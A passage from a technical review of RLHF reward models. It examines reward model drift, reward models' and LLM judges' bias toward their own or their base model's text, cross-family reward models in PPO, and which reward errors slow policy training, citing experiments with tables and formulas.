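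Only one experiment adapts the reward model to a policy during PPO. It used XSTest, a set of harmful-sounding questions, some of which the model should answer and others it should refuse. After each pass through the prompts, Wu and Choudhury sampled responses from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. The result is encouraging, but this is an easy case because the task has only two kinds of correct behaviour and the base model was Gemma 2B, from 2024.

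None of these reinforcement learning experiments compares its method with using fresh, independent labels on the current policy's responses, which is the comparison that would matter most to a developer. It would show how much of the damage from distribution shift each of these cheaper methods repairs. Ackermann and colleagues could easily have run it, since their gold model can label as many new pairs as they like.

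## Whose responses reward models score higher

In the straight-line example, the reward model overrated long responses because it had learned only from short ones. A reward model could also get some of its errors from the language model it was built on. If the policy was trained from the same language model or a closely related one, the reward model might overrate the policy's responses, which would distort any comparison with another model's responses.

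### Highest score, or just higher than other reward models give

Malik and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *RewardBench 2* with the heading "Reward models have a preference for their base model's outputs". That could mean that a reward model gives its base model's responses the highest scores. It could also mean only that the reward model ranks those responses higher than other reward models do. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose three reward models rank four writers' responses to many prompts, where 1 is the best rank, and the averages are:

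| Writer | Tulu-based reward model | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Tulu | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

All three reward models rank the stronger model first and Tulu last, but each ranks its own base model higher than the other two reward models do. The Tulu-based reward model gives Tulu an average rank of 3.3, compared with 3.7 and 3.6 from the other two. Across Tulu, Llama and Qwen, the average rank is 2.6 from the reward model built on the same model and 3.0 from the others.

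If the policy writes the best responses, every reward model may rank them first without being biased toward the policy.

Which of these matters depends on how the scores are used. When a developer mixes the policy's responses with a stronger model's, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. Results so far suggest that these scores depend far more on how capable the model that wrote the response is than on whether that model is the policy. PairRM usually ranked Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses above UltraFeedback's but Phi-2's below them. In the InCo-DPO experiments, ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scored the responses of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct higher than the policies' own. On-policy responses therefore get no general advantage, but a bias toward them could still decide close comparisons.

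### The ranking experiment in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's base model affects whose responses it scores higher. They took 977 chat prompts and collected responses from eight models. They ranked the responses to each prompt by each reward model's scores, then averaged the ranks for each of the eight models. Finally, they grouped the reward models by base model (Tulu, Llama or Qwen, all from 2024) and compared how the groups ranked each of the eight models.

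Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. Malik and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant but slight.

The reward models' lean towards the base model could have come partly from the training data, because the Tulu preference data include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models trained on those data ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mixture did. But the lean remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

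The experiment did not try to equalise the quality of the eight models' responses. Comparing reward models on the same responses removes the effect of quality if it is the same for every reward model, but not if one reward model is better at detecting a particular kind of quality. For example, Qwen might write unusually good calculations, and a Qwen-based reward model might be unusually good at checking them. That reward model would then rank Qwen higher because its calculations are better.

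Shared standards are another possible explanation. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in short bulleted lists, and a reward model built on it learns to favor lists. The reward model will rank its base model's responses higher than other reward models do, but it will also favor lists from any other source. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for a style from a preference for one model's writing. The difference matters for training a policy because a preference for lists also affects comparisons between the policy's own responses, whereas a fixed bonus for everything the policy writes would cancel out.

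There were also only three groups of base models. The error bars show how much reward models with the same base differ, so the result probably applies to new reward models built on these bases. Whether it applies to other families is less certain.

Another part of *RewardBench 2* suggests that the lean has limited practical effect. On its factuality questions, a reward model must pick the one accurate response out of four. *RewardBench 2* compared versions with all four responses from one model, where a fixed bonus for one writer can't affect the result, and versions with responses from a mixed pool. Reward models' scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85, so mixing the writers didn't greatly change which reward models did well. But only one response per question was accurate, and a slight lean would matter more among equally accurate responses.

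### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model can lean towards its base model's writing only if some of the base model's tendencies survive preference training. Accuracy scores suggest that some do. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Base averaged 64.9 on their benchmark. The best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 68.2, and the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8. All three base models share the same pretraining, so the differences come from later training.

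*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines values rather than accuracy, using prompts that ask for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Answers this short let researchers score every token in the vocabulary and see a reward model's complete ranking. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "Love" highest for this prompt, while a Llama-based one, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, ranked variations of "Freedom" highest.

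To measure such differences, they used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". They used 54 prompts to test ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

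Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers for the best thing than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflect values and not just a general tendency to score certain words higher. The two groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

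This preference is again relative. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, but they still put more communion words than agency words in their top ten. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

A second set of word lists, for five moral foundations, gave a less clear result. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst thing. If they valued authority more, those words should have ranked lower for the worst thing. Some of what a reward model inherits may therefore be familiarity with particular words.

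The ten reward models also differed in size and training. Three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked for the difference in the base models, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Compared with Gemma, Llama gave higher probabilities to agency words and lower probabilities to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference starts before any preference training.

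They also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The result is a log ratio like DPO's implicit reward, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the policy. The plain log ratio has a drawback, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weight it by the token's average probability under the two models:

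$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 scores −0.63. A junk token that goes from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ has a much larger log ratio, at 6.9, but its score is practically zero. With this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

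### How much preference data removes the difference

In the most useful experiment for choosing a reward model, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to rank the whole vocabulary.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between them narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stayed roughly constant without closing. The Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher, and the Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher.

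To test the effect of data quantity, the researchers trained other reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. The Skywork mixture, which is often used to train reward models, has fewer pairs than that.

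Some differences between reward models built on different base models persisted even after 100,000 training pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based reward model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and remained after 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. Existing Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its word preferences.

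These runs support the claim that the base model affects scores independently of the preference data. They are less informative about how much data a developer would need to remove that effect. Christian and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence. The training curves also come from a single prompt about the greatest thing ever, and ordinary preference data contain few comparisons relevant to it. A bias in how a reward model scores code, for example, might disappear much sooner because the training pairs address it directly.

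Results for single words also may not hold for full responses. A small preference for certain words might average out over 300 tokens, or it might add up. The researchers' earlier work found similar patterns in longer strings, but those strings came from a search for the highest-scoring text and were not ordinary responses.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have much more evidence about generative judges, which are language models prompted to compare or rate responses. A generative judge can evaluate its own responses, so researchers can test for self-preference directly. A scalar reward model (one that outputs only a number) doesn't write responses, so the nearest equivalent to self-preference is a preference for its base model's responses.

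A judge that picks its own response isn't necessarily biased, since the response may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for 5,364 responses from nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. The nine models then scored the same responses. The researchers fitted each judge's scores with a formula of roughly this form:

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + b\,S + \gamma\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

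Here $S$ is the human score, $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency, and $b$ is how closely its scores track the human scores. The bracketed terms equal 1 when the label applies and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, the judge scores its own response 0.25 higher than an equally good response from an unrelated model.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated responses from other models in their own families. This family bias is more relevant than self-bias when a reward model is built on a model from the same family as the policy.

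But the correction for quality depends on accurate human scores. If those scores are noisy, $\gamma$ will include some of the real difference in quality, so strong models will seem to favour their own responses and weak models will seem to do the opposite. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but those for GPT-3.5 Turbo do not.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared responses of nearly equal quality. Twenty models from 2024 and 2025 answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. As a baseline, the researchers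 measured how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

| Judge | Picked its own answer (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.8 | 41.8 | +18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 8.0 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 |
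| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 were close to neutral. A neutral result doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer after the order was swapped, so its choices depended on position, which could hide any other preference.

It seems doubtful that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style or length, as Yang and colleagues argue. The designated answer in the baseline is arbitrary, so the baseline mostly measures how consistent the judge is when the order changes. A judge that tends to pick long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own. The study is good evidence that judges differ in whether they pick their own answers over similar ones, but weaker evidence of why they differ.

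### Familiarity as an explanation

A judge usually has no label telling it which response it wrote. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that it responds to familiarity instead. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$. The consistency weight is based on a similar average, but adjusts for how predictable each position is. A model's own responses tend to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that likes predictable text will often pick its own.

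One study tested eight model judges from 2023 or earlier on Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people compare two models' responses to a prompt. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of that difference may come from noise in the human choices. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so many of the remaining 12% could be close calls that could have gone either way.

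The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. They had perplexity figures for only six of the judges, not including GPT-4. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) responses more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four were about as likely to pick a response whether or not they had written it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did, although they had written none of the responses.

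This suggests that judges favour responses because the text is familiar to them rather than because they wrote it. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results, however, because one of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text but still slightly underrated its own responses overall. The experiment also didn't vary a response's perplexity while holding its content fixed, so judges may have favoured predictable text because it was clearer or more often correct. The human choices only partly control for this.

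### A shared taste for model-written text

If judges favor familiar text, they should often agree with each other. The same kinds of text will be predictable to models trained on similar data, so a response that is familiar to the model that wrote it will be fairly familiar to other models too. Any extra preference a judge has for its own text could then be small.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides a test by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Every model judged every model's text, so the results form a table of writers against judges, like the table of invented ranks above.

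Those ranks use Żatuchin's measure, which is the average for cells where a model judges its own text minus the average for all other cells. Because every model appears once as its own judge, this removes both each writer's general appeal and each judge's general tendency to choose model-written text. The figures below are the share of choices that went to the model's description.

| Descriptions | Judging own text | Judging others' text | Difference | 95% interval |
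|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Research papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

No own-model premium is detectable here. The combined data would very probably have revealed a premium of 0.05 but could easily have missed one below about 0.03. The shared preference is large. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. The counts behind the analysis are public.

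The paper also shows why the number of models matters more than the number of judgments. Treating each of the 21,828 valid choices as independent would have made the overall premium look highly significant. Żatuchin instead reassigned the "own model" label in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large as the observed one. Malik and colleagues compared only three groups of reward models, whose labels can be reassigned in only six ways, so even a perfectly consistent lean could not get a p-value below about 0.17 on this test.

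A judge may still favour text written by another model in its family. Żatuchin cites work by Awuni and colleagues on four open-weight families, in which no judge scored its own output, yet judges preferred their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In Żatuchin's data, the only two models from the same developer showed no such effect, but one pair is too few to rule it out.

### From judges to scalar reward models

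Some findings about judges clearly don't apply to scalar reward models. A scalar reward model reads one response at a time, so the order of responses can't affect its scores. Yang and colleagues reduced judges' bias by prompting them to compare responses separately on relevance, accuracy and three other qualities, but a developer can't reduce a scalar reward model's bias with a better prompt.

A model's behaviour as a judge is also a poor guide to reward models built on it. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked its own answers less often than the baseline, but in Malik and colleagues' experiment, Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. The measures differ, but the example still shows that a judge's self-preference score can't replace a test of the reward model.

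The familiarity explanation is more likely to carry over to reward models, because it depends on what a model has learned about text, not on how it outputs its judgment. Christian and colleagues found that reward models' word rankings reflect their base models' probabilities, as this explanation would predict for one-word answers. None of these papers tests whether scalar rewards for full-length responses correlate with the base model's perplexity after controlling for quality.

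If they do, the effect would reach training runs that use only on-policy responses. Suppose the reward is $q(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is true quality and the second term is a bonus for familiarity. The base of the reward model here is also the policy's starting version. Putting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

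With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, training raises each starting probability to the power 1.2 before taking quality into account. Three equally good responses with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would end up at 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, so the policy would become more repetitive without improving. In best-of-N, the same bonus would favour the most typical of the N samples.

A reward model that shares this preference for model-written text would also mislabel other datasets. If a pair had one human response and one model response, it would mark the human one as rejected too often. These papers test that only with generative judges.

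When a pool mixes the policy's responses with a stronger model's, even a slight bias in the reward model toward one source could change the training data. For example, a pool might contain four responses from the policy and one from a stronger model, where each source's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the stronger model's average is 1 point higher, its response gets the top score for about 49% of prompts. A bonus of 0.2 for the policy's responses lowers that to about 43%. This is still far above the 20% expected if all five responses came from equally good models, but the bonus would change the chosen response for about one prompt in 17.

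## Whether a reward model from another model family trains a worse policy

Reward models only slightly favor their own base model's writing. Malik and colleagues found that the base model had a much larger effect when they used reward models to train a policy. With PPO, the policy was several points worse when the reward model came from a different line of post-training, even though those reward models scored higher on the benchmark.

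### Seventeen PPO runs from one starting policy

The runs used different reward models, but all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data, with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05. Malik and colleagues reported the average score on nine tests for the best checkpoint of each run. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

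The table also gives each reward model's benchmark score and its best-of-16 result on the starting policy's responses. All the base models date from 2024.

| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
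| Llama-Instruct-based, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other. For the last row, the researchers swapped chosen and rejected responses in the training data to make bad reward models on purpose.)

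Among the nine reward models in the top row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the policy did. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Two of the nine were built on Tulu 3 8B RL, a later model in the same lineage, and did as well as the rest, so the reward model's base doesn't have to be the policy's exact starting model.

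The closest comparisons use reward models trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. With Tulu data alone, policies trained with two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while one trained with a Llama-based reward model scored 56.4. With Skywork data added, a Tulu-based reward model led to a score of 60.4, and two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. Reward models trained with identical settings produced policies about a point apart, so a gap of 3 to 6 points is unlikely to be noise.

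All three Llama-based reward models share one base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experiment therefore compares one outside base with one lineage, and something particular to that base could explain the gap. It also doesn't really test another model family, because Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement in PPO. This excluded Qwen-based reward models.

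The two reward models trained only on Skywork data lowered the policy's score by about 2 to 3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts. They may be right, but two other differences could also matter. The Skywork mixture is less than a third the size of the Tulu data, and the Tulu data include the starting policy's own responses.

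### Better at best-of-N, worse in PPO

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking from the starting policy's responses on the best-of-N test questions, but they were poor at training that policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, trained a policy that scored 54.5. A reward model trained on flipped labels had a benchmark score of 21.9, below the roughly 25 expected from guessing, and trained a policy that scored 54.2.

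One possible explanation is that the policy drifted into responses that the Llama-based reward models misjudge. Best-of-N can't drift, because every candidate comes from the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 when $N$ is 16. PPO has no such limit, so a reward model that is accurate on the first batch can be wrong by the hundredth, as in the straight-line example.

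Drift alone doesn't fit the results very well, though. The Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models were trained on the same preference pairs, so neither had seen the new kinds of response. Drift would explain the difference between them only if a Tulu-based reward model generalises better to the responses of a policy descended from Tulu, which is plausible but untested. Over-optimisation also usually improves the policy before making it worse, and reporting the best checkpoint should capture that improvement. The three Llama-based runs peaked only 0.4 to 2.3 points above the starting policy, so if drift was the cause, it must have started to hurt early in training.

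The spread of the reward model's scores might also explain the worse policy. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues, who found that a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning depends on how much its scores vary among the policy's responses to a prompt, as well as on its accuracy. Spread doesn't affect best-of-N, which picks the same response whether two responses score 1 and 0 or 0.01 and 0. But it does affect which policy is best under the RLHF objective. If two responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\beta)$, which is almost 1 for a gap of 1 and only 0.55 for a gap of 0.01. A very wide spread can also hurt, because it has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues already had 16 scored responses per prompt, so measuring the spread would have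 taken little extra computation, but they don't report it.

The settings may also have suited some reward models better than others. Malik and colleagues took $\beta$ from earlier work, then repeated the runs that had done badly, using 0.0325 instead, but this didn't close the gap. This weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. If the problem was drift or an overly wide spread, a stronger penalty would have been the informative test.

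Another possible explanation is a formatting mismatch. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a tokenizer but mark the turns of a conversation differently. If the PPO code passed the policy's tokens to the reward models unchanged, the Llama-based ones may have received every response in an unfamiliar format. The paper doesn't describe how the code handled this difference.

One could separate some of these explanations by sampling 16 responses per prompt from a later checkpoint of a Llama-based run and having the same reward model pick the best. If it still picked well, drift would be an unlikely cause.

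Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. This is sensible when a team has the resources to train its own reward model. It's a weaker reason to reject an outside reward model that already works, because there are so few runs.

### Reward models that do come from another family

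In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, with reward models from several families. Some were scalar reward models, and others were generative judges, which reason in text before giving a score. The policy trained on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, and the reward models saw no reference answers. The table gives the policy's average score on five sets of competition problems.

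| Source of reward | Built on | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B, scalar | Llama | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | Llama | 36.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, scalar | Qwen | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judge | Llama | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judge | Qwen | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judge | OpenAI's open model | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, judge | Qwen | 41.9 |

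The reward model's family explains little of the difference in these results. The maths-specific reward model built on Qwen did no better than Skywork's general one built on Llama, and OpenAI's judge came within a point of the best Qwen judge. The differences seem to follow the model's ability at mathematics and whether it reasons before scoring. The 1.7B model judging its own responses did better than any scalar reward model, despite being much smaller.

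Llama-based reward models improved a Qwen policy on ordinary chat prompts. In runs with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 27.8 to 34.9 with the Skywork reward model and to 37.7 with Athene. It rose to 41.4 with Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge, but that judge compared responses in pairs, so model family isn't the only difference. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the policy scored about the same as before training with either Llama-based reward model.

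None of this refutes the result for Tulu, because Aggarwal and colleagues used a different algorithm and never compared two scalar reward models that differed only in their base. Their work does show that using a reward model from another family doesn't necessarily ruin training, and that a reward model's capability may matter more than its lineage.

### Judges trained on different models' responses

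Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the reward model's training responses while keeping its base fixed. They trained three judges from Qwen3-32B with one recipe and changed only which model had written the responses to be judged. For the on-policy judge, the process was:

1. Sample 16 responses per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy that the judge will later train.
2. Have GPT-OSS-120B label each response correct or incorrect, and balance the two groups.
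3. Train the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

One off-policy judge trained on responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, and the other trained on responses from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger. All three judges became more accurate on held-out responses from their own source. Llama's responses were the easiest to judge and Qwen3-8B's were the hardest.

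| Judge | Maths average | Average without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on Llama's responses | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 43.4 | 45.9 |

The off-policy judges still improved the policy by 5 or 6 points, but this was no better than the untrained judge, so training these judges did not help the policy and may have hurt it slightly. The on-policy judge beat the untrained one by 1.5 points.

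Most of that 1.5-point lead comes from one test, a 2024 mathematics tournament called HMMT. Without it, the on-policy judge leads the untrained one by 0.3 points and the off-policy ones by 1.3. Aggarwal and colleagues say they average 16 attempts at each HMMT question, but three of the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 30, as a single attempt at 30 questions would give. These are the on-policy judge's 33.3, the untrained judge's 26.7 and the starting policy's 23.3. The off-policy judges' scores, 26.9 and 23.6, don't fit this pattern. The comparison on that test may therefore be much noisier than it appears.

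Other runs give the on-policy recipe some support. When the judges could see reference answers, training on the policy's responses raised the policy's average from 41.2 to 43.2, and about half the improvement remained without HMMT 2024. On physics problems, which weren't in the training, the on-policy judge without reference answers led to a score of 18.8, compared with 16.5 for the untrained judge.

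Training a judge on the policy's responses isn't enough by itself. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B judge on Qwen3-1.7B's responses, the judge's accuracy barely changed, and the policy scored slightly lower than it did with the untrained judge (37.8 against 38.8). They conclude that the judge must be considerably more capable than the policy.

"On-policy" here also means from the policy's starting version, because the judge stays fixed once policy training begins. The experiment suggests that fitting a judge to the responses it will score first helps. It doesn't test whether continuing to update the judge, as in SAVE, would help more.

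### Which reward errors harm training

A reward model can be inaccurate in ways that don't affect the policy, so two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter for policy gradient methods, the group that includes PPO. Their theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple softmax policy. In the easiest case, each response has its own logit, which changes at the rate

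$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $V$ is the policy's average score. A response gains ground only if it scores above the average, and a rare response gains slowly however good it is.

Suppose the policy can give three responses, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The table compares an accurate reward model with one that wrongly scores the 0.8 response at −1.

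| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Logit's rate, accurate scores | Logit's rate, mediocre scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.015 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.29 | 0.8 | +0.365 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.70 | −1 | −0.379 | −0.014 |

With accurate scores, the mediocre response's logit rises 25 times as fast as the best one's. Once the policy writes the mediocre response nearly every time, the average score is close to 0.8, so both logits barely change and progress stalls. With the wrong score, only the best response's logit rises. An accuracy benchmark would count this error against the reward model, even though the error speeds up learning.

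Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is $p$, training takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with accurate rewards, and at most on the order of $1/p$ with the helpful error. When $p$ is one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, ignoring constants. The true delay may be longer, since the bound for accurate rewards is a minimum.

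They sort errors by their effect on the true reward:

- Scoring a bad response above the best one is harmful, because the policy can settle on it.
- Giving a bad response a middling score is also harmful if the response is common at the start and its score beats the policy's average. The policy can stall there, as it did at the mediocre response.
- A wrong score that stays below the policy's average is usually benign, because the response loses probability anyway. The exception is when the response is actually one of the best.
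- Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never writes have little effect.
- A low score for a mediocre response can be beneficial, if that response is more common at the start than the best one.

The claim about rare responses seems to contradict the drift explanation, in which errors on initially rare responses do the damage. The proof resolves this, because it covers only a limited training time. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of wrongly scored responses. Training on the wrong scores stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of training on the true ones up to time $T$ if the starting probability of $\mathcal{Z}$ satisfies

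$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \leq \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error and $B$ the largest length of a response's feature vector. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is about 5 in a million at $T = 1$ and 2 in ten billion at $T = 2$. The guarantee soon becomes too strict to apply, which leaves plenty of room for drift in a long run. In the straight-line example, responses of length 5 began at 1% and ended at more than half.

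Shang and colleagues also found signs of the stall in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts with two formatting constraints. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. This didn't happen with every pair of constraints, and in some cases half credit worked better.

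The theory may explain the Llama-based reward models' results in PPO. These models may rank the top few responses well but give middling scores to common, poor ones, which would hurt PPO more than best-of-N. Nobody has checked whether their errors follow this pattern.

### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its best-of-N performance well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance. For PPO, the correlation between benchmark score and results is about −0.7 across 14 runs, excluding the three reward models with flipped labels. This is partly because the Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the lowest PPO results. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4, largely because the two reward models trained only on Skywork data have fairly high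 benchmark scores but weaker PPO results. Other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern.

Shang and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies in a larger set of runs. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, with each of 13 reward models, and repeated every run three times. They used ArmoRM as a proxy for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts and used ArmoRM to judge both accuracy and gain, so an unsuitable benchmark can't explain the low correlation.

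Their alternative measure forgives errors that the theory treats as benign. It counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\bigl(r(x,y_c),\, \bar V(x)\bigr)$$

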